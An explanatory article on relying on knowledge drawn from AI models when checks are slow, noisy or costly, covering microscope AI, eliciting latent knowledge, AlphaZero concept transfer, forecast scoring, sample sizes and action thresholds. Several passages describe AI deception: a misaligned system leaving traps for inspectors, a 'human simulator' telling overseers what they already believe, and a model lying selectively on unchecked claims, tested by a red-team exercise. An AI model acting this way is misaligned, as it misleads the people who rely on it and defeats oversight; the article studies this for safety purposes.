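# Knowledge taken from AI models when the checks are slow or noisy

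## Taking knowledge from a model, and the claims that are slow or noisy to check

An artificial intelligence (AI) model is a program that gets its abilities from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Most people know these models as assistants that write text or code, but models are also a source of knowledge about the world. A model may estimate the probability of a war, identify a substance in the blood that appears years before a disease, or predict the effects of a new law. A person can check some of these claims in minutes, but others take years or a lot of money to check, or can be checked only against evidence so noisy that a false claim can pass for a true one. People generally have to decide whether to use these harder claims before they know if they are true.

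Here, a *claim* is a statement about the world that someone gets from a model, either from its answers or by studying its internals. A *check* is any observation of the world that is evidence for or against a claim.

Nearly all current models are neural networks, which pass an input through many layers of simple numerical units. The values these units take are the network's activations. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design the training but almost never understand the mechanisms it produces. They add that a network that outperforms human tools in some science probably represents something internally about the subject that people do not yet know.

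### Microscope AI

In 2019 Chris Olah led a team at OpenAI working on interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. He proposed trying to extract that hidden knowledge directly. Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2019) described the proposal in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence), and Olah confirmed in the comments that the account was fairly accurate. The proposal is called *microscope AI*, a name Olah credits to Nick Cammarata.

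Researchers first train a model to predict some body of data, then use interpretability tools to find out what it has learned about the data. People use those findings to choose their own actions. The model never acts in the world, unlike an agent, which chooses and carries out actions itself. Olah's example is a microscope version of Google Translate, which would give a linguist access to all the knowledge of language behind the ordinary product's translations. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) gives a similar example of an AI trained to predict the stock market, which might develop many interesting hypotheses about the world while its developer would see only its price predictions.

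Part of the appeal is safety. Olah objected to the assumption that the field has to build agents, because agents are dangerous. In the discussion under Hubinger's post, Steven Byrnes argued more specifically that a microscope AI need not model the effects of its own outputs, and that a system that doesn't model those effects cannot manipulate its readers. But he doubted that the method automatically provides this property, since a misaligned system could in principle leave traps for the people who later inspect it.

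Olah himself thought microscopes were unlikely to compete with agents, and he put most of his hopes in other uses of interpretability, such as auditing a model before release. A second doubt is whether people could understand what they found. Olah expected a network's concepts to become easier for people to understand as its ability approached the human level, and more alien beyond it. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) give some support for the latter in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*. They studied a chess network of grandmaster strength and could read human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy from its early layers, but with only 50–65% accuracy from the deeper layers that drive its strongest play.

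Daniel Filan reviewed the post about a year after it appeared and proposed Go as a test. Go players had learned a good deal from superhuman programs' moves and estimated chances of winning, but Filan knew of no new Go knowledge that anyone had obtained by looking inside the programs.

Even a perfect method for reading what a network has learned would not check whether it is true. A network that predicts well on average can still have learned a false generalisation about the one question someone cares about, and the method would accurately reproduce that generalisation.

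### Eliciting latent knowledge

Asking a model a question takes much less work than examining its internals. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), written for the Alignment Research Center, explains why the answers may not convey what the model has worked out. Its example is an imaginary building, the SmartVault, that guards a diamond.

The vault has a camera and too many actuators for a person to operate, so an AI system operates them. The system's core is a predictor that takes the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show. People judge whether the forecast footage looks good, another model learns to imitate their judgements, and the system searches for action sequences that this model scores highly.

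Footage can look good even if some sequence of actions has replaced the diamond with a fake or tampered with the camera. To forecast that footage correctly, the predictor must represent the tampering in some form, although nothing on the screen reveals it. *Latent knowledge* is information of this kind, which shapes a model's predictions but does not appear in its output. When people say that a model "believes" something, they may mean only that its predictions depend on an internal state that represents it.

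More cameras would help, but Christiano and colleagues did not want to rely on them. A sufficiently capable system might find plans that defeat every sensor, and they thought that continually adding sensors to guard against one's own security system was an unstable arrangement. They considered a way to ask the predictor questions instead, such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. Developers attach a second output, the *reporter*, which uses the predictor's internal computation to answer. They train the reporter on situations simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, then hope that it stays accurate where people are not sure.

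At least two very different reporters would get full marks in that training:

- The *direct translator* converts the predictor's own picture of the situation into human terms. If the predictor tracks what occupies each point in space, the translator goes through the points, finds the diamond and answers accordingly.
- The *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the footage and gives that as its answer.

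In simple situations the person is right, so the translator and the simulator give the same answers. When the tampering is good enough to fool a person, the translator answers that the diamond is gone and the simulator answers that it is there. Both fit the training data equally well, and if the people who label the data make a mistake, the simulator fits better because it reproduces the mistake.

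This is a thought experiment with a worst-case standard. It shows that the training permits a human simulator, but the three say it is not obvious which reporter would actually emerge. In 2021 they hoped for significant progress by the end of 2022. In 2025 Sharkey and colleagues still listed extracting latent knowledge among the goals of their field. They judged that the field was a considerable distance from achieving most of those goals, despite various methods meant to read a model's beliefs directly from its activations.

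The difficulty is worse for slow claims than it is in the vault. There, people can label the easy cases because they can see how those cases turned out. For five-year forecasts, there may be hardly any labelled cases to start from. A human simulator asked for such a forecast would return whatever its overseers already found plausible, so they would learn nothing from it and might well become more confident.

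### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

In chess, researchers have carried out the whole process, from finding knowledge in a network's activations to teaching it to people and testing the result. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, reached superhuman strength by playing against itself, without learning from human games. McGrath and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, still found many familiar human chess concepts in its activations. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for unfamiliar ones.

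The researchers had some reason to expect that AlphaZero had concepts human players lacked. In one late layer, its activations spanned 8,269 independent dimensions for positions from its own games, compared with 7,857 for positions from grandmasters' games.

Schut and colleagues represented a concept as a direction *v* in the space of AlphaZero's activations. Before each move, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations and settles on one. For a given position, let *z*⁺ₜ be the activations at step *t* of the continuation it prefers and *z*⁻ₜ those at the same step of an inferior one. The researchers looked for the sparsest *v* (the one with the smallest sum of absolute entries) for which *v*·*z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v*·*z*⁻ₜ at every step. Such a direction represents something the preferred continuation has more of throughout. They ran this search on positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, differing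 modestly in strength, disagreed about the best move.

Most directions found this way are worthless or already familiar, so each had to pass two filters. The first tested whether the direction could be taught. An earlier version of AlphaZero, chosen because it agreed with the finished version on fewer than 20% of the direction's example positions, trained on some of those positions and was tested on others. The direction passed only if the earlier version improved, and improved more than it did after training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. The second kept a direction only if patterns from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct it better than patterns from human games could, and it removed 27.1% of the remainder.

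Four grandmasters, all present or former world champions, then took a test in three phases. Each first solved puzzles illustrating three or four concepts, then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's continuations, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. The grandmasters were not told which concept each puzzle illustrated, and the puzzles were randomly assigned to the first or last phase.

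| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Everyone improved, and the average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and fell on 2. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12 for the average gain. But if the concept is the unit of analysis, the standard error must be at least 0.3, given this pattern of rises and falls in whole-puzzle scores. The gain would still be clearly above zero, though by a much smaller margin.

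They call the result a proof of concept, which is a fair description. Only four grandmasters took part. The lesson may also have primed them to look for strange moves in general, and none of them studied random AlphaZero positions for comparison, as the artificial student had. A position counted as solved if the grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move, so the score measures agreement with the teacher. That is acceptable in chess, because AlphaZero has shown its strength by winning games.

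The study goes about halfway toward answering Filan's challenge. It used the model's internals to group positions into lessons, but the grandmasters studied moves.

### From quick checks to impossible ones

Schut and colleagues chose chess partly because a new idea is easier to validate there than at the frontiers of science or medicine. A strong engine can assess a move in seconds. A program can likewise verify a mathematical proof line by line once someone has written it in a formal language, and a programmer can run computer code against a set of tests. Even these checks have limits, since code that passes every test may fail on an input nobody tried.

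The hardest claims to check are those that no observation can settle. Suppose a model's answer is that a certain war would have broken out decades ago if one treaty had collapsed. The treaty held, so nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. People can still argue about the claim, sometimes well.

Most of what governments, doctors and investors want to know lies between these ends. Forethought observes that building technology usually has better empirical feedback than understanding the world, which includes forecasting, policy development and geopolitical strategy. Three quantities describe how poor the feedback on a claim is.

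*Delay* is the time between acting on a claim and getting the result of a check. *Noise* is the chance variation that can make a check support a false claim or count against a true one. *Cost* is whatever the check consumes in money, labour or harm to the people involved. The three vary separately. Checking an astronomer's prediction of an eclipse in 2060 involves a delay of decades, but almost no noise and no cost. Checking whether a coin lands heads 51% of the time involves almost no delay, but so much noise that it takes about ten thousand tosses to tell 51% from 50%. A drilling crew can establish within weeks, and with little doubt, what lies in the rock under a particular stretch of seabed, but at enormous expense.

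Spending more money reduces noise more easily than it reduces delay. A larger trial averages out more of the chance variation, but a five-year forecast takes five years to check regardless of the budget.

Slow checks also weaken a model's training. Forethought expects developers to have plenty of material for training models on questions about tomorrow's newspaper, much less for questions one to twelve months ahead, and no ground truth beyond a year, where they would have to rely on human feedback. The person who receives a long-range forecast therefore cannot verify it in time, and the model's developers may have had only human opinion to correct it with. A human simulator would also go unnoticed under these conditions.

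### Three cases

The first example is a forecast in which a model gives a 15% probability that two neighbouring states, now at peace, will go to war with each other within five years. Checking it takes almost no effort, because newspapers will report the answer. A forecast question's *resolution* is the moment it gets its official answer. This question could resolve next month if war breaks out, but otherwise it resolves only when the five years are up. The check is also very noisy, because there is only one outcome, and a 15% probability is compatible with both war and peace. If war comes, the model may still have had the odds right, and if it doesn't, the true odds may have been 2% or 40%.

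In the blood marker example, researchers train a model on blood samples, study its internals, and conclude that a high level of one protein identifies people who will develop a disease such as Alzheimer's within ten years. To check this directly, they must follow healthy people for a decade, which is expensive. Old frozen samples from people whose later health is on record would shorten the wait, if a suitable collection exists. The check is also noisy, because some diagnoses are wrong and chance affects who gave blood. The pattern may reflect the hospital that supplied the samples rather than the disease.

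In the last case, a city government asks a model about policing, and the model predicts that concentrating patrols on a few streets will cut robberies by 10% over the next year. This is a *causal forecast*, an estimate of what an action would change compared with not taking it. Crime figures arrive every month and cost little to collect, so delay is the smallest problem in checking the forecast. The larger problems are that robberies vary from year to year anyway, extra patrols may change how many get recorded, and the city will never observe the same year without the policy. Even if robberies fall by 10%, they might have fallen without it.

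The foreign ministry, the clinic and the city council all have to choose before the full result is in. Waiting is also a choice, and it can leave the ministry unprepared, patients untreated or robberies unprevented. How much must they take on trust when they can test so little in time?

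## Estimating how long a check will take and how much it will show

Before running a check, people can estimate how likely it is to answer their question. They need to know how large an effect would matter and roughly how much the results vary by chance. Sometimes they find that a check would take years and would still probably miss a real effect, so the money is better spent on something else.

### Scoring a forecast

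The usual measure of accuracy for yes-or-no questions is the *Brier score*. For one question it is (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster's overall score is the average over all questions, and lower is better. Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2025) point out in *ForecastBench* that answering 50% to every question gives a score of 0.25.

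If the true probability of an event is *t*, a forecast of *p* has an expected score of *t*(1 − *t*) + (*p* − *t*)². The first term comes from chance, which no forecaster can remove, and the second is the penalty for being wrong. Forecasters therefore get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. But *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) calculates that an error of ten percentage points adds only 0.01 to a score that is typically around 0.25.

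In the war example, the model's forecast of 15% will score 0.0225 if peace lasts and 0.7225 if it doesn't. A rival model's forecast of 40% would score 0.16 or 0.36. Peace would make the first model look better, but peace is only 1.4 times as likely if the true probability of war is 15% as it is if it's 40% (0.85 ÷ 0.60). After waiting five years, the foreign ministry would have learned very little about which model to believe.

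Forecasters are *well calibrated* if events they give a 30% probability happen about 30% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. To measure this, an evaluator sorts the forecasts into bins, such as 20–30%, and compares the average forecast in each bin with how often the events happened.

A well-calibrated forecaster can still be useless. *Calibeating* (2022) compares two forecasters in a place where it rains every other day. One forecasts a 100% chance of rain on the rainy days and 0% on the dry days, while the other forecasts 50% every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0 and 0.25.

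Better forecasts can have worse calibration. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. Giving each of them a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated. A better-informed forecaster might give 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to everyone else. One of the five front-runners wins, so the 10% forecasts come true 20% of the time and the calibration is worse. But the Brier score is better, at 0.0085 compared with 0.0099.

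The Brier score combines both properties. With the forecasts sorted into bins,

Brier score = calibration error − refinement + *b*(1 − *b*)

where *b* is the share of all the events that happened. Calibration error is the average squared difference between the forecasts and the observed frequencies. Refinement measures how far the frequencies in the bins differ from *b*, so it is high when a forecaster separates likely events from unlikely ones. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, scored several AI models on 1,499 questions. GPT-5 Mini had a slightly lower calibration error than the larger GPT-5 (0.015 compared with 0.018), but a worse Brier score (0.155 compared with 0.149) because its refinement was lower.

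The last term depends only on the questions. Someone who always forecasts the correct base rate scores 0.25 on events that happen half the time and 0.0475 on events that happen 5% of the time, so Brier scores from different sets of questions are not directly comparable. The fairest way to compare two forecasters is to give them the same questions.

### How many questions it takes to compare two forecasters

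When both forecasters answer the same questions, an evaluator can subtract one's score from the other's on each question and average the differences. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this paired comparison because the same questions tend to be hard for everyone, and subtracting removes much of that shared variation. For example, Karger and colleagues estimated a Brier score of 0.096 for superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments, and 0.122 for the best AI model they tested. The 95% confidence intervals of the two scores overlapped, but the paired comparison still showed a clear difference.

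Let *d* be the true gap between two forecasters' average scores, and let *s* be the standard deviation of the differences on individual questions. Over *n* independent questions, the average difference has a standard error of *s*/√*n*, which is its typical chance variation. Researchers conventionally call a difference significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero in either direction. When there is no true gap, this happens 5% of the time. They also usually want 80% *power*, which is the probability of getting a significant result if the gap is real. For that, the true gap must equal 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Solving for *n* gives a simple form of Miller's sample-size formula:

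*n* = 7.85 × *s*² / *d*²

Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds reported in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that superforecasters led the best AI models by 0.017 on Karger and colleagues' benchmark. The superforecasters and the latest models had answered different questions, so the formula applies to a new test in which both answer the same ones. Assuming a standard deviation of 0.15, that test needs about 611 questions (7.85 × 0.0225 / 0.000289).

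| True gap in Brier score | Independent questions needed | Needed if questions come in groups of ten with correlation 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 1,770 | 4,950 |
| 0.017 | 611 | 1,710 |
| 0.030 | 196 | 550 |
| 0.050 | 71 | 198 |

The 611 depends heavily on the assumed standard deviation of 0.15. A standard deviation of 0.10 would reduce it to about 270, and 0.20 would raise it to about 1,090. MacKay gives a way to estimate *s* before any questions resolve. He proves that the part of *s* due to chance in the outcomes cannot exceed the typical (root-mean-square) difference between the two forecasters' probabilities, which an evaluator can calculate as soon as both have answered. A value of 0.15 would fit forecasters who typically differ by about 15 percentage points.

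If the true gap is 0.017, a test with only 100 questions would detect it about 20% of the time. Any significant result in the superforecasters' favor would also exaggerate the gap, because the observed difference would have to be at least 0.029 to be significant. *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World*, by the forecasting website Metaculus, reports similar results from a simulation that compared a perfect forecaster with others whose probabilities contained random errors. With 100 independent questions, even a fairly large difference in skill was statistically significant less than half the time. In contests of 50 questions, a forecaster who was wrong by 6.5 percentage points on average beat the perfect one about 24% of the time.

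MacKay applied the same reasoning to his own win in his mathematics department's contest to forecast the 64 matches of the 2010 football World Cup. He won by a margin of 0.002, but estimated that a winner would need a margin of about 0.02 to be almost certainly the best forecaster. He concluded that he had probably been lucky.

A small difference in Brier score can reflect an important error about rare events. If events have a true probability of 1%, a forecaster who gives them 5% scores on average only 0.0016 worse per question than one who gives them 1%, but a ministry might prepare very differently for a risk five times as large. One commenter on Metaculus' simulation suggested that a difference too small to detect in 100 questions may not matter, which is true for some uses but not all.

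### Questions that share causes

The figure of 611 applies only if the outcomes are independent. Paleka and colleagues give the example of someone in September 2024 forecasting American politics and economics in 2025. Many of the answers depended on who would win the presidential election, so a forecaster who guessed the winner correctly would do well on many questions at once.

If questions come in groups of *m*, and the score differences within a group have a correlation of ρ, Miller's method amounts to multiplying the required number of questions by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, which statisticians call the *design effect*. For groups of ten with a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 2.8, which raises the required number from 611 to about 1,700. Adding more questions to the same groups soon helps very little, because at this correlation even an unlimited number of questions about one election would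 be worth no more than five independent ones.

Real design effects can be larger. Miller found that, on a reading test with several questions about the same passage, the correct standard error was about three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent. The test was therefore about as precise as one with a ninth as many independent questions.

This problem is easy to overlook in a varied set of questions. Bosse and colleagues used 1,499 questions, of which 121 concerned diplomacy over the war in Gaza. They asked an AI model to compare pairs of questions within each topic, and it rated 70% of the pairs as being about completely different people, organisations or events. But different events can have the same cause, such as the collapse of a ceasefire.

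### Trials and rare events

A medical trial usually compares two groups of different people, called arms, so it cannot use paired differences. If each person either dies or survives, and the death rates in the two arms are *r*₁ and *r*₂, the number needed in each arm is

*n* = 7.85 × [*r*₁(1 − *r*₁) + *r*₂(1 − *r*₂)] / (*r*₁ − *r*₂)²

Suppose a clinic wants to know whether screening people for the blood protein, and treating those with high levels, would reduce deaths during the trial from 2.0% to 1.5%. The formula gives about 10,800 people per arm, or 21,600 in total. The trial needs so many because few of them will die. The expected number of deaths is 216 without screening and 162 with it, so the result depends on a difference of 54 deaths.

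Sometimes a check finds no bad events. If the true rate is *r*, the probability of seeing none in *n* independent cases is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *r* gives an upper bound of about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, which is known as the *rule of three*. If none of 300 patients has a serious side effect, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. To rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000, researchers would need about 30,000 patients with no serious side effects.

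By the same rule, a model with no errors in 50 checked claims could still be wrong up to about 6% of the time. This bound holds only if the 50 claims are a fair sample of the claims that people will rely on. If they were the easiest to check, the error rate on the others could be much higher.

### What a positive result is worth

A significant result does not mean that a claim is 95% likely to be true. That probability also depends on the power of the test and on how plausible the claim was beforehand. Bayes' rule combines them:

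probability true after a positive result = (prior × power) / [prior × power + (1 − prior) × false positive rate]

Suppose 100 out of 1,000 claims from a model are true, a prior probability of 10%. A test with 80% power and a 5% false positive rate will pass 80 of the true claims and 45 of the 900 false ones. A claim that passes is therefore 64% likely to be true (80 out of 125). If the test has only 20% power, it will pass 20 true claims and the same 45 false ones, and the probability falls to 31%.

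Low power makes negative results less informative too. A claim that fails the stronger test has only a 2% chance of being true, but one that fails the weaker test still has a 9% chance, almost the same as before the test. Someone who spent years on the weaker test would probably get a negative result and learn almost nothing from it.

The prior is often the least certain number in the calculation. After a positive result from the stronger test, someone who initially thought a claim was 50% likely would be 94% confident in it, while someone who started at 10% would be 64% confident. They can therefore disagree about whether to act even when they agree on how strong the evidence is.

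A second positive result helps a lot if its errors are independent of the first result's errors. Two passes on the stronger test would raise a claim's probability from 10% to about 97%. But if both studies used blood samples from the same hospital, and the hospital's storage method affected the protein, the second study could have the same error as the first. Enlarging either study would not fix this, because a larger sample reduces chance variation but not an error that affects every observation.

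Testing many claims at once also produces more false positives. If researchers test 100 proteins that have nothing to do with a disease, about five will pass at the 5% level by chance. Models increase this risk because they make it easy to generate many candidates. A simple correction is to divide the 5% by the number of claims, but for 100 claims this makes the required sample about 2.4 times as large. Looking at a trial's data repeatedly and stopping at the first significant result also raises the false positive rate.

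Choosing the best of many forecasters has the same effect. Paleka and colleagues call this a winner's curse, because the model at the top of a ranking has probably been lucky as well as skilful. The curse is worse when questions share a cause, such as an election result. A model that treats one result as certain is more likely to come first than a model that gives honest probabilities, but also more likely to do very badly. The organisers can reduce the problem by retesting the winner on new questions that depend on different events.

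### Questions without a clear answer

All these calculations assume that someone can establish what happened. In the war example, the ministry must decide in advance whether a border clash that kills 30 soldiers counts as a war. If the ministry waits until after such a clash, people who relied on the forecast may be tempted to choose the definition that makes it right.

Even carefully written questions sometimes fail. Bosse and colleagues generated their questions automatically and had a human expert check 100 of them. From this sample, they estimated that about 4% had no valid answer and needed to be cancelled, compared with about 8% historically on Metaculus. One failed because a US government shutdown had stopped collection of the data it relied on. They also estimated that their automated system recorded the wrong result for about 5% of questions. It had particular trouble confirming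 that an obscure event had not happened, since finding no news of one proves little.

A few errors like these can hide a real difference in skill. Suppose the better forecaster gives 1% to an event, the other gives 10%, and the event doesn't happen. The better forecaster gains 0.01 on that question. If the evaluator wrongly records that the event did happen, the better forecaster loses 0.17 instead. Errors like this on 5% of questions would reduce the average lead by 0.009, more than half of the 0.017 gap.

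### Time and money for the three cases

The ministry can test many of the model's forecasts together. To tell whether events the model rates at 15% happen 15% of the time rather than 25%, it would need roughly 110 independent forecasts at that rating. There may not be that many possible wars with separate causes. If the ministry also wants to compare the model with human experts and expects a gap of about 0.017, it needs about 1,700 questions in related groups.

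Paying people to check the answers is affordable. Bosse and colleagues found that a person with AI assistance took 13 minutes on average to establish the answer to a question. At that rate, 1,700 questions would take about 370 hours, which would cost $18,500 at an assumed $50 an hour. Their questions covered the last months of 2025, and writing and resolving them took less than four months in total. The same process would take more than five years for questions about events five years away.

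Human forecasts are harder to get in such numbers. Karger and colleagues recruited 39 superforecasters for nine days to cover 200 questions, so covering 1,700 would take more than eight times as much work. In late 2024, Metaculus offered $30,000 in prizes in a three-month contest for forecasting bots, and had ten professional forecasters answer 122 of the questions. The professionals did better than the best bot, but the difference was not significant. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* reports that in a later season, professionals led the top bots by 1.25 points per question on the site's own scale, with a 95% interval from 4.87 points ahead to 2.37 behind. If the true lead is 1.25, Metaculus would need about 17 times as many questions for an 80% chance of detecting it.

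For the blood marker, suppose that 5% of people with a low level of the protein develop the disease within ten years, compared with 10% of those with a high level. The trial formula also applies here and gives about 430 people per group. If only one person in ten has a high level, researchers must test about 4,300 people to find 430 who do. Following 860 people for ten years at an assumed $500 per person per year would cost $4.3 million. If doctors miss one diagnosis in five, the observed rates fall to 4% and 8%, and each group needs about 550 people. Old frozen samples would shorten the wait, but researchers would need them from just as many people.

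In the policing example, suppose the chosen streets have 400 robberies a year. If robberies were independent events, the predicted 10% fall would be only about one and a half times the typical chance variation in the difference between two years. Comparing the year before with the year after would have about a 30% chance of detecting the fall. To raise that to 80%, the city would need to compare nearly four years without the extra patrols, when about 1,490 robberies would be expected, with an equally long period with them. If the patrols cost $1 million a year, the test would cost nearly $4 million. The city could get an answer sooner, at about the same cost, by sending patrols to nearly four times as many similar streets for one year.

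In practice robberies are not independent, since one gang may commit dozens. If this tripled the variance, the city would need about 11 years of patrols on the original streets.

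## Deciding how sure to be before acting

People who must use a claim before a check can settle it have to decide how sure they need to be. The *assurance level* for a use of a claim is how probable the claim must be, and which kinds of error must be guarded against, before that use is justified. It depends on what people gain if the claim is true, what they lose if it is false, and whether a useful check will arrive in time.

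### The action threshold

Let *p* be the probability that a claim is true, *B* the gain from acting on it if it is true, and *L* the loss from acting on it if it is false, both compared with not acting. The expected value of acting is *pB* − (1 − *p*)*L*, which is positive when

*p* > *L* / (*B* + *L*)

If *B* is 100 and *L* is 400, the threshold is 400/500, or 0.80. The units can be dollars or years of healthy life, because only the ratio of *L* to *B* matters.

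Doctors know this rule as the threshold model, which Pauker and Kassirer developed for treating patients whose diagnosis is uncertain. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, write it as 1/(1 + *B*/*H*), where *L* is replaced by *H*, the net harm of treating someone who doesn't have the disease. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* notes that a doctor may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but will want to be almost certain that a patient has cancer before starting chemotherapy.

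The threshold for acting can be far below one half. If contingency planning for a war would waste 1 unit in peace and bring a net gain of 20 in war, the threshold is about 5%. The foreign ministry should therefore make plans whether it believes the model's forecast of 15% or the rival model's 40%. It needs to know which model is better only for decisions with a threshold between the two forecasts. Evacuating its citizens might be one such decision. If that would waste 1 unit in peace and bring a net gain of 3 in war, the threshold is 25%.

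### When a check is on the way

The basic rule compares acting with never acting. Often people can also wait for a check and act only if the claim passes. Suppose the check is perfect, but the delay destroys a fraction *d* of the gain. Waiting is then worth *p*(1 − *d*)*B*, since nobody acts on a false claim. Acting now is better than waiting when

*p* > *L* / (*dB* + *L*)

The only change is that *dB* replaces *B*, because someone who acts now instead of waiting gains only the part of the benefit that the delay would have destroyed, but still risks the whole loss. If the delay would destroy 30% of the benefit, the threshold for acting now rises from 0.80 to 0.93 (400/430). If it would destroy 90%, the threshold is only 0.82 (400/490), because little of the benefit would be left by the time the check arrives.

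Real checks are sometimes wrong. If a claim is true with probability *p*, acting on it gains 100 if it is true and loses 400 if it is false, so acting now has an expected value of 500*p* − 400. Suppose a check has 80% power and a 5% false positive rate, and waiting for it reduces the gain by 30%. Waiting, then acting only on a positive result, has an expected value of 0.8 × 70*p* − 0.05 × 400(1 − *p*), or 76*p* − 20. Acting now is better when *p* is above about 0.90. When *p* is below 0.26, the expected value of waiting is negative because the claim would still be too doubtful to act on after a positive result.

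| Check available | Worth waiting for if *p* is above | Act now if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.80 |
| Perfect, delay costs 30% of the gain | 0 | 0.93 |
| Perfect, delay costs 90% of the gain | 0 | 0.82 |
| 80% power, 5% false positives, delay costs 30% | 0.26 | 0.90 |
| 20% power, 5% false positives, delay costs 30% | 0.59 | 0.82 |

Economists have found the same pattern in decisions about new technology. *Population-level intervention and information collection in dynamic healthcare policy* describes a model by McCardle in which a firm adopts a technology if its expected benefit is above an upper threshold, rejects it if the benefit is below a lower threshold, and pays for more information if the benefit is between the two. As the firm learns more, the thresholds converge.

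The case for waiting for better evidence is therefore strong only when that evidence will arrive before most of the benefit is gone. It is also weaker when people can reverse the action. Suppose they act now and stop as soon as a perfect check shows that the claim is false, so they suffer only a tenth of the loss. If waiting would lose 30% of the gain, the threshold for acting now falls from 0.93 to 0.57 (40/70).

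*Calculating the Expected Net Benefit of Sampling for Survival Data* distinguishes two policies for new treatments. Under "approval with research", patients get the treatment while researchers collect more data, and under "only in research", the decision waits for the data. Waiting may be better when the treatment has high upfront costs or when it would be hard to change clinical practice back. But waiting can have irreversible effects too. *Investing in climate change adaptation and mitigation* points out that being unable to recover money sunk in a project is a reason to delay, but that greenhouse gases also accumulate irreversibly, which is a reason to act early.

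### Measuring the cost of delay

Krebs, Bubela and colleagues (2025) propose in *Putting the substance in substantial evidence* that drug regulators use this reasoning to define how much evidence is enough. In their definition, evidence is substantial if waiting for more research would harm patients' health at least as much as the research could be expected to improve it.

They give an invented example in which a new drug cures an estimated 65% of patients and the existing treatment cures 55%, though both figures are very uncertain. A cure is worth ten years of good health, 500 patients a year need treatment, and a further trial would take two years to report. They calculate that the trial would save 435.5 years of health by reducing the chance of choosing the wrong drug, while the delay would lose 127.4, so the regulator should wait for the trial's results.

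That result assumes that patients left uncured during the two years could take the new drug afterwards, so the figure of 127.4 includes only the health they lose during the delay. If they couldn't take it later, the 900 patients on the old treatment would lose an average of one year each (a 10-point lower chance of a ten-year benefit), or about 900 years in total before discounting. In that case, the regulator should approve the drug immediately.

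A quick, rough check can be worth more than a slow, precise one. Hagiwara, Paoli and colleagues (2022), in *A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs associated with uncertainty*, compared two hypothetical tests of a chemical that might cause deaths in a population of 350 million. One test took a year, and the other took five years but left much less uncertainty. If both had given instant results, the slower test would have been worth more ($36.7 billion compared with $31.4 billion). After accounting for the delay, the faster test was worth more ($28.9 billion compared with $23.1 billion). But when the researchers assumed that regulators already knew more about the chemical's toxicity, the slower test was worth more.

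The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2023) applied the framework to a choice between a five-day animal study of gene activity and the traditional two-year rodent study. The agency reports in its summary that the option based on the five-day study was most often preferable under the assumptions it considered.

### Rare errors and chosen errors

A probability of 0.95 can come from a source whose errors are random, or from one that is reliable except in certain situations. The difference matters when errors do more harm in some situations than in others.

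Suppose a model supplies 1,000 claims, 99% of them true. Acting on a true claim gains 100. Acting on a false one usually loses 400, but for ten of the claims it would lose 100,000 each. If the ten errors fall at random, the expected loss is about 14,000, far less than the gain of 99,000. If they all fall on the ten claims with the larger loss, the total loss is a million, even though the model is still 99% accurate.

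*Average-case assurance* is evidence that errors are rare overall. *Worst-case assurance* is evidence that errors are not concentrated where they do the most damage, whether through a systematic fault or selective deception by the model. The human simulator described earlier has a systematic fault, since it goes wrong in the cases where the people relying on it would not notice. A deceptive model could give false answers only on claims that nobody was going to check.

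Worst-case assurance is much harder to get. Christiano and colleagues pursue it through a game in which a "builder" proposes a way to train a model and a "breaker" describes a situation where it would fail. If that situation is possible, however unlikely, the builder has to try again. A method that fails this test may still work well in practice.

Forethought suggests an experiment using forecasts of events a few months away. A red team, whose job is to attack the system, would make AI advisers as subtly misleading as possible, and researchers would see whether the people taking the advice noticed. If those people made terrible forecasts, developers should assume that a scheming AI could also mislead them about events years away. Good forecasts would be less informative, because a capable model might be better at deception than the red team.

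### Low stakes and high stakes

In some settings, it is enough to know that an AI system behaves well on average. Christiano (2021), in *Low-stakes alignment*, calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of the system's decisions and only about its average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. Developers then don't have to anticipate every difficult case, because if the system does badly on an unfamiliar kind, they can retrain it on those cases before the errors add up to much. Christiano calls the rest of the problem "handling catastrophes", where a few decisions can do irreversible harm before anyone can respond.

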